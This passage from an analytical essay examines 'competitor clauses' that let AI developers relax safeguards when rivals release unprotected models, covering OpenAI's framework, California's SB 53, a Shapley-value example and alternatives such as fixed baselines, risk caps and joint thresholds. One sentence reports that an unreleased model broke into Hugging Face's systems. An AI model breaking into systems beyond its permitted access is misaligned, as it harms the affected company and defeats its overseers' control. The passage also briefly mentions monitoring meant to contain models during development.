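OpenAI did not use the clause in either of its best-documented release decisions. It judged gpt-oss to be below High, so it had no High safeguards to relax. For Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called for stronger safeguards once the model had reached Critical. If OpenAI did use the clause, the third condition would require it to tell the public.

The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI still used the existing framework to judge Astra two weeks later. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November included no replacement.

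State law may limit how OpenAI could use the clause. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework and to justify any material change to it within 30 days. OpenAI's framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. Any relaxation would also have to meet that commitment, though OpenAI sets most of those levels itself.

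### When each developer can point to another

The main objection to such clauses is that every developer can point to another, so nobody's contribution counts. For example, three companies might have equally capable models. Harm is $1 million a year without any of the models and $11 million if at least one is available without safeguards. Releasing the other two the same way adds no harm because attackers need only one.

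If all three models are available, each company can correctly calculate that its own marginal risk is zero, since withdrawing its model alone would change nothing. Yet the companies have together added $10 million of harm a year. This differs from a gradually rising baseline, where each release adds a little harm, because here the later releases add none.

Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint effect, called the Shapley value. It takes every possible order in which the companies could have released their models and averages what each company added. In this example, whoever goes first adds $10 million and the others add nothing. Each company goes first in a third of the orders, so its share is:

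$10 million ÷ 3 ≈ $3.3 million a year

A government could use this figure to divide liability or the cost of defences. It would not help a company predict the effect of withdrawing its model, which is still zero. A company that uses that zero to deny responsibility is using the wrong calculation.

Competitor clauses could also let companies weaken their safeguards because one competitor was careless. Suppose four companies each block 90 percent of attempted misuse, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50 percent. If the other four all had OpenAI's clause, its fourth condition would let each of them fall to just above 50 percent. Only the second condition might stop them, and each company would assess it separately. If the fifth company had comparable safeguards, none of the others could use the clause.

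SB 53 avoids part of this problem by not counting foundation models as public sources. The three companies in the example could not cite one another's models to exclude the risk posed by their own models' answers. But this only affects what the companies must assess and disclose. The law does not require them to restore a safeguard that a rival has made less useful.

### The argument against restraint by one company

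Defenders of these clauses can reply that if attackers can get the same help from a rival, strict safeguards may prevent no harm while inconveniencing legitimate users, who may leave for that rival. OpenAI gives a version of this reason in the clause, noting that a rival's unprotected system would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company makes a similar argument about development, that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors.

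Safety measures can require substantial computing power and delay training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards. These measures were meant to contain OpenAI's own models during development, so they are only a rough guide to what preventing misuse would require. They also show that a company can adopt demanding measures without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

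As with open-weight releases, the argument is strongest when a rival's model is already public. OpenAI's clause rules out relaxing safeguards because of a prediction, but it also covers a rival that has developed a system without releasing it, and attackers may have no access to that system.

### Fixed baselines, total caps and joint thresholds

A fixed baseline prevents one developer from using another's release to make its own model look less dangerous. OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical risks. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to measure over time. Researchers running a trial in 2026 cannot easily recreate the internet of 2021, because search results now include AI-written text and many participants have already learned from AI models.

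A fixed baseline also becomes less useful for choosing between releases once every leading model gives much more help than the tools of 2021, because the comparison no longer shows which new model would add harm. A company might then have to keep safeguards that prevent nothing. That may be acceptable for biological weapons, where wrongly removing a useful safeguard could do far more harm than keeping a useless one, but it is harder to justify for minor fraud.

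A cap on total risk would address the combined harm directly. A regulator would have to measure that harm for all models together, because the companies' separate marginal risks can add up to zero, as in the example. SB 53 provides for no such measurement. Each developer assesses its own models, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents from 2027. Those summaries could help, but rare disasters may not appear in them until it is too late to prevent the harm.

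The regulator would also need a rule for who has to stop when the total reaches the cap. Letting companies use up the cap in order of release would encourage them to rush. Equal shares would treat a company with excellent safeguards the same as one with none. Governments could instead sell permits, as some do for pollution, but they would need a reliable estimate of each model's risk to set the price. Nobody can recall published weights, so for open models the regulator could only prevent further additions to the total. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than a cap because it limits how much one decision can increase risk but allows the existing total to stay high.

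Under joint thresholds, developers would agree in advance on the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. If everyone complied, no company could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival that had none. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed shared standards of this kind. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and limits that change over time would govern how far AI could exceed human abilities.

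The proposal leaves open where the thresholds would be and how a developer would pass them. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could track general ability but would be a poor guide to misuse, since two models with the same score might differ greatly in hacking or biology. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which also has little to do with whether its help is already available elsewhere. Without agreed numbers, a company could not know when it had to stop. Still, Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, was too harsh in dismissing a proposal presented as a starting point as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

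The state laws do not set those numbers either. SB 53 lets each large developer define its own capability thresholds, so two companies can treat equally dangerous models differently and both comply. A common legal threshold would prevent this within a state or country, but developers elsewhere could still publish comparable models. Companies under the stricter rule would then argue again that their safeguards were preventing little harm.
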